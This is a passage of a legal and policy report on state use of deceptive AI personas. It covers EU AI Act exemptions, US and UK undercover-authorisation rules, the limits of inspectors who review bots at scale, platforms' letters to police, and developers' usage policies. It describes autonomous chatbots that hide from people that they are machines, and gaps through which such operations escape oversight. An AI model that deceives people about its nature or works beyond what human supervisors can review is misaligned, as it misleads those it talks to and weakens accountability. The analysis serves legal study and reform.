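Stings may also affect trust in real evidence. Men who look for children online learn from every publicised case that the child may be an officer using an AI portrait. Police welcome that as deterrence, but it could also let a man caught writing to a real child claim he thought she was a police bot, though this is a prediction, like most of the harm to trust.

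## Which laws exempt the state from rules on AI deception?

Unlike the UN resolutions against disinformation, some newer rules on AI deception carry fines or prison sentences. These rules would otherwise apply to police decoys as readily as to fraudsters' chatbots, so lawmakers have mostly kept them from covering the state. Some wrote an express exception, and others drafted the rule too narrowly to cover police.

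An exemption means that a rule does not apply, while an authorisation is approval of a particular act by someone with the power to give it, such as a judge or a minister. Germany's law on synthetic abuse images has both, since the criminal code exempts investigators from the ban but a court must still approve each operation. Several of the AI laws below have an exemption but don't require authorisation.

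### The EU's disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and supply them or put them into use, and deployers, who use them professionally. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must build chatbots that let people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, pictures, sound and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and any AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

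All these duties now apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed much of the Act in July but changed these duties little. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the stricter rules for listed high-risk uses, which include some police uses, start only in December 2027.

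| Duty | Who must comply | In force since | Exception for fighting crime | Safeguards in the wording of the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reveals that it is AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Yes, except for systems the public uses to report crime | Yes |
| Machine-readable mark | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Yes | No |
| Deepfake label | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |
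| Label on AI text of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |

Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Irish law firm William Fry (2026). Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public bodies, so companies that sell personas face a greater risk of being fined than police forces do.

### What "authorised by law" means

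The exceptions cover AI that the law has authorised "to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". For chatbots, Article 50 makes the exception "subject to appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties". The exceptions for marks and labels lack that phrase, so a literal reader could conclude that police may post an unlabelled deepfake without any safeguards.

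Guidelines published by the European Commission (2026) on 20 July close much of that gap. Under them, a use is "authorised by law" only if a law clearly sets out its purposes and circumstances and provides safeguards. The same definition applies to the rules on marks and deepfake labels. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

The guidelines list an "AI-undercover agent" among the systems the exception can cover. Under the guidelines, the law need not mention AI, as long as the AI is used within an activity the law permits, so an undercover statute from the 1990s could be enough. Parliaments therefore do not have to rewrite their police laws for every new tool. But those laws were written on the assumption that each false identity would take up an officer's time, so their safeguards may do little to limit software that runs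 3,000 chats at once.

"Authorised by law" means only that a parliament has permitted a kind of activity. An individual persona does not need approval unless national law separately requires it.

The exception for chatbots removes only the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. The European Commission states that the rules on documenting and disclosing evidence still apply, so a suspect who isn't told during the chat may still be entitled to learn before trial that they were talking to AI.

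### How the duties fall on the four levels

A level 3 persona doesn't need the chatbot exception, because the European Commission places AI replies outside the duty if humans properly review and send them as the main participants in the conversation. It isn't enough that an officer could step in. If a force lets software reply alone while a detective watches several screens, the persona is level 4 in law as well as in practice, and the force needs the exception.

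The exception does not cover ordinary commercial image generators, because it applies only to systems that the law has authorised for fighting crime. A portrait that a detective makes with a commercial generator therefore carries a hidden mark, and Article 50 obliges the provider to give people who see the picture a way to detect it. A suspect could check the portrait in seconds, with far more certainty than by asking a chatbot whether the face looks real. Police would need a version of the generator that leaves out the mark. The guidelines seem to allow one, because they judge a system with both police and ordinary uses by the particular deployment.

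The duty to label deepfakes applies to content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A detective's age-regressed face probably qualifies, since the detective exists. A portrait of an invented child is less clear because it depicts nobody, but under the guidelines a photorealistic image is more likely to count as a deepfake. This uncertainty doesn't matter for police where the exception covers them, but it does for private predator hunters. The French streamer who used AI filters to pass as an adolescent girl would be exempt from labelling if his hobby were purely personal, but regular income from broadcasting would make it professional. He would then have to label the girl as fake, which would reveal the sting to his targets.

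### The exclusion for armies and intelligence services

Armies and intelligence services don't need any of these exceptions. Article 2(3), reprinted in *Article 2 Scope* by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, removes AI systems from the whole Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies whoever carries out the work, so a contractor hired to run fake accounts for an army is also exempt. The exemption doesn't require safeguards or a law authorising the use. This is the clearest case of exemption without authorisation, although national law may still require approval.

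The usual justification for the EU AI Act's military and national security exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. That explains why the EU doesn't supervise the German or French intelligence services, but the exemption also covers systems from outside the EU whose output is used in the Union exclusively for military or national security purposes. It isn't limited to member states' forces. Read literally, the exemption means that a foreign army using AI-made accounts to influence Europeans has no duty under the Act to label anything.

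The Act doesn't apply when a domestic intelligence service uses a synthetic persona to infiltrate an extremist group. If police then use the same persona to gather evidence for a prosecution, the Act does apply, and they need a law that authorises this and includes safeguards. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and suggests that a future court ruling could narrow the Act's exclusion. Until then, agencies have an incentive to call borderline work national security.

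The July amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives police a defence, so Germany keeps its power to use synthetic images. A parallel ban on realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent has no such exception. Both bans took effect on 2 December.

### American exceptions

American rules cover much less, so the state needs fewer exceptions. The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real images. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication harmed them or was meant to.

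The offence does not cover "a lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of federal, state or local police or of a US intelligence agency. The list omits the military, although some of its branches are intelligence agencies. Congress has used almost the same words since the 1980s in its laws on computer crime and false identity documents. The exemption depends on some other source of legal authority but doesn't name one, and the Act doesn't say who must approve the activity, for how long or in what form. Where state law doesn't set these rules either, a sheriff's own decision may be enough to authorize the activity.

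Few synthetic personas would need this exception, because most don't depict an identifiable person. It matters when police borrow a real identity, as the DEA agent did with Sondra Arquiett's photographs. If an agent today generated intimate pictures of a real woman to make a fake page more convincing, the Act would not make this a crime as long as the operation was lawfully authorised. She could still ask the platform to remove the pictures, and the Act requires it to do so within 48 hours of a valid request, with no exception for pictures that police posted.

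The NO FAKES Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give people a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Because it protects real people, it would affect an officer who clones an informant's voice but not one who uses an invented persona. Its best-known exclusions cover news, documentaries and satire, so police would want a clearer exemption before cloning anyone.

Exemptions vary between states and sometimes within a single statute. Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law exempts lawful criminal investigations from its ban on sexual deepfakes but not from its ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. Legislators could foresee a detective needing a sexual deepfake, but no legitimate investigation requires a deepfake of a candidate a month before a vote.

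State bot laws usually don't cover police work because they regulate other activities. Maine's law covers chatbots that deal with consumers in trade. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, published by Public.Law, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. California's law doesn't specially exempt the state. Its definition of "person", reprinted by LegalFina, includes government agencies, so a city that used undisclosed bots to win a referendum would break it.

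A wider bill, California's AB 410, failed. According to *California AB 410* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, it would have banned deceptive bots generally unless they disclosed what they were, with penalties of $1,000 per violation. Its definition of "person" included government, so police bots would have had to disclose themselves unless another clause exempted them. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* a committee held it on 29 August 2025, and the two-year session has since ended.

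### Who may run covert influence from the United States?

None of these American laws covers fake accounts aimed at foreigners. Statutes about which agency may act in secret limit those accounts. The National Security Act defines covert action as influencing conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, and it requires the president to approve such action in a written finding and inform Congress. The definition excludes "traditional military activities."

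For years lawyers argued over whether online propaganda under false names was a traditional military activity. Congress settled this in the defence budget act of December 2019, which affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment" and declared them traditional military activities. The same fake account can therefore need the president's approval if the CIA runs it but not if the army does. The military is exempt from that requirement but still has its own chain of approval. The Pentagon's campaign against the Chinese vaccine in the Philippines began within months of the change.

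The change also means that military operations no longer counted as covert action fall outside the National Security Act's ban on covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. A different statute forbids the Pentagon to spend money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. The better-known Smith-Mundt Act applies only to the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters. Since 2013 it has let them make their foreign programmes available in the United States, but it still bars them from spending money to influence American opinion.

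These bans depend on what an agency intends, where it spends its money or which department it belongs to. Those tests worked reasonably well when propaganda travelled by leaflet and short-wave radio. But a Tagalog post on X about a vaccine is as visible in California as in Manila, and readers who don't know Tagalog can translate it with a click. If the military meant the post only for Filipinos, the bans probably don't cover it, however many Americans read it.

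AI makes the problem worse when the software picks whom to answer. US Special Operations Command wants AI agents to answer critics individually, and some of those critics will be Americans who live abroad, write in another language or don't state their nationality. At level 4, the command's assurance that it doesn't target the American public would depend on a program's guess about who is American. An officer who approves each reply can at least stop when a profile suggests that the person is American.

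In Britain, by contrast, a minister's authorisation creates the exemption. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise acts abroad for which a British officer would otherwise be liable at home. The Act's nearest equivalent to the American domestic bans is narrower, and forbids the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ to further the interests of any British political party. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere in British public life for a foreign power, including by misrepresenting who one is. British officials need no exception from that offence because they don't work for a foreign power, but an American officer running personas that pose as British voters might well commit it.

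### One police chatbot in Germany, California and Britain

Suppose a police force runs a chatbot that poses as a 14-year-old girl. It has an AI-generated portrait and replies to men who message it first in a chat room, and officers don't check each reply.

In Germany, a charity or private person running a chatbot with an AI-generated portrait would face the full set of duties. The company that provides the chatbot would have to make it disclose that it is an AI, and the portrait would have to carry a hidden mark and might need a visible label. A hobbyist who built his own bot might still be covered, because the exclusion for personal use applies only to deployers and he may count as a provider. Terre des Hommes, the charity behind Sweetie, could not lawfully run its planned chatbot there without a disclosure that would end most of the conversations. The crime exception would not clearly help,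 since the guidelines extend it beyond the police only to other public authorities.

The exception lifts all of these rules for the German police if German law authorises the bot, which is uncertain. The Code of Criminal Procedure regulates undercover investigators, but defines them as police officers who work under a lasting false identity, and a chatbot is not an officer. Police could argue, as under the Dutch grooming law, that the officer who set up the persona acts through it. They could also rely on their general power to investigate, but the provisions granting it contain little on circumstances or safeguards, which the European Commission expects the law to specify. No German court is known to have decided the question. An express clause, like the one parliament wrote for abuse images, would be a much safer legal basis.

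**California's** bot law doesn't cover the chat, whoever runs the bot, because the supposed girl isn't selling anything or seeking votes, so police don't need an exemption. That changes if the bot answers people who respond to an advertisement for paid sex, as New York's Transaction Intercept does. It would then be hiding that it's artificial to encourage a man to agree to a purchase, and the law has no exception for police. Prosecutors could argue that no real sale was on offer and that legislators had shopping and elections in mind. Even if they lost, the jury would probably still see the chat, because California's constitution generally prevents courts from excluding relevant evidence from criminal trials.

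The wording of a newer Californian law on companion chatbots could cover police bots, though its drafters probably didn't intend that. Since January 2026, the law has required operators to tell users who might mistake a chatbot for a person that it is AI. It describes a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and an undercover persona is meant to do much the same. The law's exceptions include customer service and video game bots, but not police bots. A court would probably find that the law doesn't apply, because a police force doesn't offer the public a companion service, but legislators could remove the doubt with a single sentence.

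In **Britain**, no general law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI or deepfakes to carry labels, so neither police nor private hunters need an exemption. The offence of sending false messages would rarely apply to either, because it requires an intention to cause harm and the lack of a reasonable excuse. Official undercover work online normally needs authorisation under surveillance law, whether or not AI is involved. The EU's military exclusion is the opposite, since it grants an exemption without requiring authorisation.

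| Place | Duty on a private person with the same bot | What frees the police | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bot must reveal itself; portrait must carry a mark and perhaps a label | The AI Act's crime exception | Whether German law authorises a bot |
| California | None for ordinary chat; disclosure if the bot encourages a sale | Narrow drafting, with no police exception | Advertisements for paid sex; companion chatbot law |
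| Britain | None specific to AI | Nothing to lift | Whether approval rules written for people fit software |

In a chat room, the Californian bot may end up talking to a man in Munich. The AI Act applies to foreign deployers when their system's output is used in the EU. It exempts foreign police who work with European forces under an agreement with adequate safeguards, but not those who act alone. A chance contact would probably fall outside the Act, because its preamble refers to output intended for use in the Union. If the Californian officers see that the man is German and let the bot continue, it becomes harder to argue that the Act doesn't apply, and the simplest solution is to hand the case to the German police.

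## Who authorises and checks these operations?

Even when an operation is exempt from an AI law, older rules on undercover work, written for human officers, settle who in a police force or an army may start it and who finds out if it goes wrong.

### Who gives permission?

British law classes both undercover officers and paid informers as "covert human intelligence sources". The *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (2000) defines such a source as a person who forms or uses a relationship to obtain information secretly. Under the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources Revised Code of Practice* (2022), a superintendent can approve an informer, but an undercover police officer needs an assistant chief constable's approval. The approving officer must believe that the deployment is necessary and proportionate, and must consider its effect on bystanders.

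Police report each undercover deployment within seven days to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge who oversees covert powers. Once an officer has spent a total of twelve months on the same operation, the chief constable can extend the deployment only with the agreement of a judicial commissioner, one of the senior judges who assist the Commissioner.

In Germany, a public prosecutor must consent before an undercover investigator starts work under a lasting false identity. A court must also consent if the operation targets a particular suspect or takes the officer into a private home. A detective who briefly uses a made-up name in a chat room usually needs neither consent. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people online can seldom rely on a chat partner being who he claims to be. A chatbot that keeps the same name and biography for months is much closer to a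 lasting false identity than to a brief chat.

In the United States, the FBI follows guidelines that the attorney general issues. The head of a field office can approve an undercover operation for six months and renew it for another six. A committee at headquarters reviews sensitive cases, such as those involving political or religious groups, but no judge takes part. Undercover work generally becomes an "operation" after more than three substantive contacts with the people under investigation, and several online messages can count as one contact. Whether the threshold applies per person or in total makes no difference when a detective is chatting with one suspect. But a bot that talks once to each of 500 people would generally need approval only if the threshold applies to the total.

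The FBI guidelines don't bind city police or county sheriffs unless they are working with the bureau. More than twenty American cities and counties have ordinances on police surveillance technology, and most of these require an elected council to approve a tool before police use it. New York's ordinance only requires police to publish a policy. Oakland's, one of the strictest, covers software that collects or analyses information about identifiable people. That would almost certainly include Overwatch, which scans social media for suspects, but probably not an ordinary image generator that a detective uses for a portrait. In 2024 San Francisco voters weakened their ordinance by letting police try new technology for a year before submitting a policy.

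Britain has no equivalent vote. Chief constables have mostly paid for AI from their own budgets and answer for it to elected police and crime commissioners, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a government factsheet.

Military influence operations need even less outside consent. Congress normally learns of a CIA covert action before it starts. The defence budget act of 2019 requires only a quarterly briefing to Congress's defence committees on clandestine military operations online that have already been carried out. Reuters reported that a secret order in 2019 let commanders bypass the State Department, and that at least six senior diplomats objected to the campaign against China's vaccine but failed to stop it.

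| Operation | Who approves it | Outside consent |
|---|---|---|
| British undercover officer | Assistant chief constable | Judicial commissioner after 12 months |
| German undercover investigator | Prosecutor | Court, for a particular suspect or a private home |
| FBI undercover operation | Head of a field office | None; headquarters reviews sensitive cases |
| American county sheriff | The sheriff | Elected council, where an ordinance requires it |
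| Clandestine Pentagon campaign | Military commanders | None; Congress hears afterwards |

### Is a chatbot a "source"?

The British definition of a source covers "a person", and the Home Office published its code two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a level 4 persona befriends a suspect, a force could argue that no person formed the relationship and so there is no source. It might then seek approval only for surveillance. In police forces a superintendent can give that approval, and the commissioner isn't told about each case.

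The better reading, as with the Dutch grooming law, is that the officer who set up the persona acts through it and is therefore the source. The Home Office code supports this. It tells anyone who interacts online for a public authority under a hidden identity to consider whether they need approval as a source, and notes that covertly manipulating a relationship can interfere with a person's right to private life even if police learn nothing private. The person receiving the messages needs that protection whether or not software wrote them.

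One approval may cover several sources only if their tasks, targets, risks and effects on bystanders are the same, so a force could not use one approval for 50 undercover officers working on drug dealing, trafficking and protest. But if the officer is the source, one officer with 50 personas counts as a single source. When several officers share one persona, the code requires the approval to identify each of them, but that passage does not limit how many personas an officer may have.

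Whether a judicial commissioner must approve a deployment depends on how many months it lasts, which is also a poor measure for a bot, because a bot can hold more conversations in a week than an officer holds in a year. Forces can build up an identity without approval, since under the code following people and liking their posts is too slight to form a relationship. A program could prepare hundreds of accounts this way before anyone had to authorise them.

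Hiring a contractor would weaken the controls further. In Britain, the stricter rules for undercover officers cover only people who hold a post in a listed public body. If a company's employee ran the persona, as Pinal County's agreement with Massive Blue suggests, the employee would probably count as an ordinary source. A superintendent could approve that person, and no judicial commissioner would have to agree after twelve months.

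Parliament could fix this by making the approval cover the persona as well as the officer, and by limiting how many people the persona may contact.

### Limits once the conversation starts

Every British source must have a handler, who directs the source's work day to day, and a second officer, who supervises how the force uses the source. The Home Office code requires a new review if the work changes significantly. It also warns that oversight may suffer if a source has much better technical skills than the handler. This applies even more to a handler in charge of a language model.

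In Operation Detect, one of the code's hypothetical examples, officers join online groups suspected of sharing abuse images. When they pick out suspects for closer contact, a senior officer decides whether to approve the contact under the same operation or a new one. A bot that chooses its own suspects could need this decision dozens of times a day, and the senior officer would have to approve requests without reading them or slow the software down.

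The Cook County bot exchanged nearly 8,500 messages in three weeks. At ten seconds a message, one supervisor could read them all in three working days. If a bot exchanged six messages with each of 100,000 people, reading them at the same speed would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work. A simple remedy would be to cap the number of open conversations for each supervisor, and to make the software stop and wait when a contact seems to be a victim or a child.

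American police units that investigate child exploitation have stricter rules in one respect. The Justice Department funds 61 regional task forces on condition that they follow common standards. The current text isn't public, but older versions have surfaced. Those versions allow only sworn officers on duty to work undercover, and tell them to let the suspect set the pace and subject of the conversation. Officers may send pictures only of adults who have consented. If the current standards keep the first rule, a task force could let AI draft messages for an officer (level 3), but letting a bot chat alone or a vendor's employee work undercover would break it. Caleb's invented face doesn't fit the last rule well, because there is nobody to give consent.

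The Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 also lets a senior British police officer authorise a source to commit a crime if it is necessary and proportionate. The force must notify a judicial commissioner within seven days, but the source can act at once and the commissioner's comments aren't binding. The act doesn't list forbidden crimes. Ministers argued that human rights law already rules out the worst ones, and that gangs could use a list to test whether newcomers were sources.

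An approval makes the specified crime lawful. In principle, it could therefore cover an officer who posts a synthetic abuse image to enter a closed forum, an act for which the ordinary defences offer little protection. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that public bodies authorised 1,018 people to commit crimes that year. IPCO's inspectors found that some approvals for undercover officers described the crime only in general terms. An officer can still use judgement when an approval is vague, but a language model given the same wording might go much further. The officer who set it up would probably have to answer for any crime outside the approval.

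Some recent guidance does address AI. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 name undercover AI agents, and the New York police policy of March 2026 covers one chatbot in detail. IPCO (2025) said it would focus on how AI increases the number of people authorities can investigate and changes the intrusion on their privacy. Inspectors now ask about systems that work autonomously, adapt to new information or generate text and images. A level 4 persona does all three. IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework* adds questions for each stage from concept to use of the results, but it is general advice, not the legal test.

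For intelligence work, the most relevant documents are proposals. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, discusses using digital personas to recruit agents and recommends legal safeguards and oversight. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, considers how officers should use AI to collect secrets. It sets covert action aside, though its author calls the consequences there "profound".

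### Records

A British force must keep details of each approval, the tasks it gave the source and the results of reviews for at least five years. If a source works without lawful approval, the force must report the error to the commissioner, normally within ten working days of establishing that it occurred. When a company runs the software, the messages may be stored on the company's servers, and the force can produce only what its contract lets it retrieve.

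Criminal Legal News asked whether Overwatch's logs carry digital signatures and whether detectives could leave messages out. A signature is a code that no longer matches if anyone edits the message. To reveal deleted messages as well, each signature must also cover the one before it, so that a missing entry breaks the chain. A police force could also require the vendor to send it a complete copy of the logs every day, which would protect the evidence if the company went bankrupt or lost the contract.

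Koebler filed a public records request with Cochise County for privacy assessments, retention rules, security audits, misuse reports and any case files that involved Overwatch. An inspector would probably need the same records. It is unclear whether the pages the county released included any audit.

### Reviewing operations afterwards

In 2024 the British commissioner's inspectors visited every undercover police unit in the country, interviewed staff and examined a selection of operations. They found good compliance overall and made 17 recommendations, all of which the police accepted. The police received the full findings, which the annual report only summarises.

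Between 2020 and 2024, judicial commissioners approved 482 extensions for undercover officers beyond twelve months and refused none. Inspectors examine each operation before a commissioner sees it, so a force can fix a weak case or drop it early. The lack of refusals alone therefore doesn't show whether the commissioners are too lenient.

The commissioner's office (IPCO) is short of money, and its inspection workload is growing. It reports that the number of undercover renewals coming up for inspection rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024. The government then cut IPCO's budget for 2025–26 by about 4%, to £15.31 million. If each persona counted as a source, a force that ran 50 of them for over a year would increase the number of extensions by about half from the 102 in 2024. If only the officer counted as a source, the inspectors' workload would barely change, but many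 of the conversations would go unreviewed.

The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 after revelations about the Special Demonstration Squad, a London police unit that infiltrated political groups from 1968 with no oversight from outside the police. Officers took the names of dead children for their false identities, and some had sexual relationships with women who didn't know they were police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *UK 'spy cops' tactics unjustified*.

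The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1* (2023) covers the years to 1982. Its chairman, Sir John Mitting, concluded that police should have closed the undercover unit in the 1970s, and judged that only three of the groups it infiltrated had posed enough of a threat to justify infiltration. Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means* compares those three with more than 1,000 infiltrated groups, though that total may include later decades. The unit's main purpose was to help control public order, but Brian's *The #spycops scandal* found that few of its published reports contained anything useful for that and that most described ordinary meetings.

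Brian counts 144 undercover officers in political groups between 1968 and 2010. Their managers had to find, train and pay each one, and still sent them into groups that posed no threat. Pinal County's contract allowed up to 50 personas at once. A force with cheap personas would have less reason to choose its targets carefully.

The Undercover Policing Inquiry may never reach current practice. Its *About the Inquiry* lists a third module on current undercover policing and how it should work in future. But on 16 July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on whether to change the remaining work. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, retires in 2027, and ministers haven't appointed a successor. The consultation's options are a narrower inquiry, a review without legal powers to compel evidence, or voluntary disclosure by the police to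 victims, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). Ministers expect to decide early in 2027.

The government has a point about the delay. Even a barrister who represents people in the inquiry accepted, in Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Submissions on Consultation* (2026), that no inquiry should last as long as this one. Campaigners answer that police caused much of the delay with hundreds of applications for secrecy, and they object that the Home Office is deciding the future of an inquiry into its own role. That conflict of interest is a good reason to leave the decision to someone else. The module on current practice is the part most worth keeping, because it could deal with AI personas before police use them widely.

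In Memphis, a federal court checks whether police comply with a 1978 order against political surveillance. The order followed the city's burning of its files on activists in 1976, after some activists tried to see the files. After the "Bob Smith" ruling in 2018, the judge required better training, written rules for searching social media and a process for approving investigations that might affect free speech. He also appointed an independent monitor and ordered the city to file a list of its officers' social media search terms every three months. For an AI persona, the equivalent record would be its instructions and a list of everyone it had contacted.

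In September 2022, weeks after researchers exposed the military's fake accounts, Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, ordered commands to account for their online influence work. The Pentagon kept the review internal. Reuters later reported, citing a person with knowledge of a Pentagon audit, that General Dynamics, the contractor on the vaccine campaign, had hidden its accounts badly and that commanders had too little control over such contractors. The company still won more such work in 2024. The audit's reported criticism of poor concealment is worrying because better concealment would make the next campaign harder for the public to find.

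### What the public can find out

The British commissioner publishes the number of undercover deployments, extensions and approved crimes each year, which is more than the FBI publishes. But his figures count officers, not personas or the people they contact, and the government did not publish the 2024 report until December 2025. According to the website of his office, IPCO, freedom-of-information law doesn't cover the office, and since 2024 it has also exempted information held by other authorities that came from the office or concerns its work.

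American federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and let others leave out individual uses that the law protects from disclosure. If an inventory lists no persona tool, the agency may not have one or may have withheld the entry. State and local police, the only known buyers of Overwatch, don't have to appear in these inventories. The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, but entries for police use will go into a section closed to the public.

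The inventories would be more useful if agencies had to state how many entries they withheld in each category, such as undercover work. Suspects would learn nothing about any persona from the number, but legislators would know there were withheld entries to ask about.

### Who found the problems first?

Outsiders exposed most of the known abuses. In 2010 a woman known as Lisa found a passport showing her partner's real name, Mark Kennedy. He was an undercover officer who had deceived her for six years. Senior officers had approved his deployment under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Kate Wilson, another woman he deceived, took the police to a tribunal, which ruled in 2021 that they had violated her human rights.

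Lawyers for Memphis activists exposed "Bob Smith" through a lawsuit. The Norwegian newspaper VG revealed that Australian police were running the Childs Play forum. Reporters used public records requests to uncover Overwatch. Graphika, Stanford and the Citizen Lab identified fake accounts that no legislature had publicly questioned. In Michigan, judges noticed gaps in police records of two decoy operations.

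Outsiders tend to discover careless operations, because they rarely see those that leave no trace. Official inspectors can open the files, but they depend on what the agency tells them. In 2022, inspectors found serious failings in how MI5 had handled Agent X, an informer accused of abusing a former partner. But MI5 also assured them, wrongly and more than once, that it had never departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informers are. The BBC revealed that an MI5 officer had discussed Agent X with one of its journalists.

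IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced the findings of an investigation into false evidence that MI5 gave to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said that such failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

Complete logs of an AI persona's chats could let inspectors rely less on an agency's own account, but only if inspectors could read the logs directly instead of asking the force or the vendor to select them.

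## How should AI developers and platforms treat state users?

Private companies hold many of the records that an inspector would need. A platform such as Facebook hosts the fake account, and a developer such as OpenAI may run the model that writes its messages. Both kinds of company have rules against deceiving people and have had to decide whether those rules also apply to governments.

### Facebook's letters to the police

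In October 2014, Facebook publicly objected to a page that a DEA agent had built in Sondra Arquiett's name. Joe Sullivan, its chief security officer, wrote to the head of the agency that such deception threatened "the integrity of our community", as CNN (2014) reported. Facebook shut the page down and asked the DEA to confirm that it had stopped impersonating people. When the digital rights group EFF wrote about the letter that week, it was unclear whether the agency had replied.

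Many police agencies besides the DEA have used fake profiles. EFF cited a 2013 survey in which more than 58% of 500 mostly municipal police agencies reported using them to gather information. Several agencies that openly allowed the practice had accepted Facebook's terms when they opened their official pages.

Facebook's second letter, dated 19 September 2018, was to the Memphis police about "Bob Smith", the fictional protester. EFF had contacted the company after a lawsuit exposed the account. Facebook disabled it, then found and disabled six more fake accounts run by Memphis police that nobody outside the department had known about. It also added a sentence to its guidance for police saying that its ban on fake accounts applies to them.

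EFF doubted that a warning would deter anyone, because these accounts are usually discovered after they have served their purpose. Courts give police little reason to worry about breaking a platform's rules. A presenter at a 2016 conference in Indiana told prosecutors that evidence from a fake profile "may still be used in court" even though the profile broke Facebook's terms.

The third letter went to the Los Angeles Police Department, whose guide let officers set up a "Fictitious Online Persona" without paperwork or a supervisor's approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta Fires a Warning Shot Against Police Surveillance*. On 11 November, Meta (2021), Facebook's newly renamed owner, told the chief of police that the legitimacy of such policies "may be up to the LAPD", but that officers on Facebook had to follow Facebook's rules. Meta also objected to a contractor that had collected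 users' data for the police, since it bars developers from using its data for surveillance.

Facebook wrote each letter after outsiders had exposed the practice, and the agencies lost only the accounts that Facebook found. It could also have closed the departments' official pages, but EFF pointed out that residents would then lose public safety information. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy still bans profiles created to deceive others.

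Meta's ban on fake accounts also happens to protect the company. New Mexico's investigators posed as children on its platforms before suing it, and the rules that Meta quoted to Los Angeles forbid false dates of birth and profiles for children under thirteen, so investigators who pose as children to test whether a platform endangers them must break its rules. The ban is still reasonable, but Meta is a poor judge of which fake accounts serve the public.

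### Quieter treatment for the military

The Intercept reported in December 2022, based on internal company emails, that an official working with US Central Command had sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in 2017 and asked it to "whitelist" them. Twitter did so, which shielded the accounts from its spam and abuse filters. Some of them disclosed their link to the American government at the time but later hid it. The emails suggest that Twitter's managers knew about covert military accounts by 2020, two years before the company helped remove the pro-American network.

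Facebook also dealt with the Pentagon in private. According to Reuters' 2024 investigation of the Pentagon's campaign against China's Covid vaccine, Facebook staff told the military in mid-2020 that they had easily spotted its fake accounts and that the accounts broke the company's rules. The military replied that many of them served counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop the Covid propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed up.

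That December, by contrast, Facebook publicly announced that it had removed the accounts linked to the French military. The two cases may have differed in ways that outsiders can't see, and Meta did later name the US military in connection with the 2022 network. But a sheriff or a French officer had more reason than an American general to expect public exposure.

### What the developers' policies ban

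A developer's usage policy sets out what people may do with its models. Users accept it as part of their contract, so it binds them, unlike the lists of unsuitable uses that developers publish in a model's documentation. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) separates rules on content from rules on types of use. A model can apply a content rule based on the request, for example by refusing to write a sexual story about a child. A rule on use depends on the user's purpose, and the model has only the user's account of it.

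Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on deception. The current version has been in place since 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids fake personas and accounts that mislead people about who is behind them or whether they are talking to a human. It also bans hiding who sponsors a message meant to sway public opinion, and building or selling tools for such campaigns. Police may use Anthropic's models for legal research, but not to decide whom to investigate or to monitor a person's online activity or associations without consent.

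OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, impersonation and election interference. They also forbid any use for law enforcement, intelligence or national security "without our review and approval". OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, each limited to one partner, one use and stated conditions.

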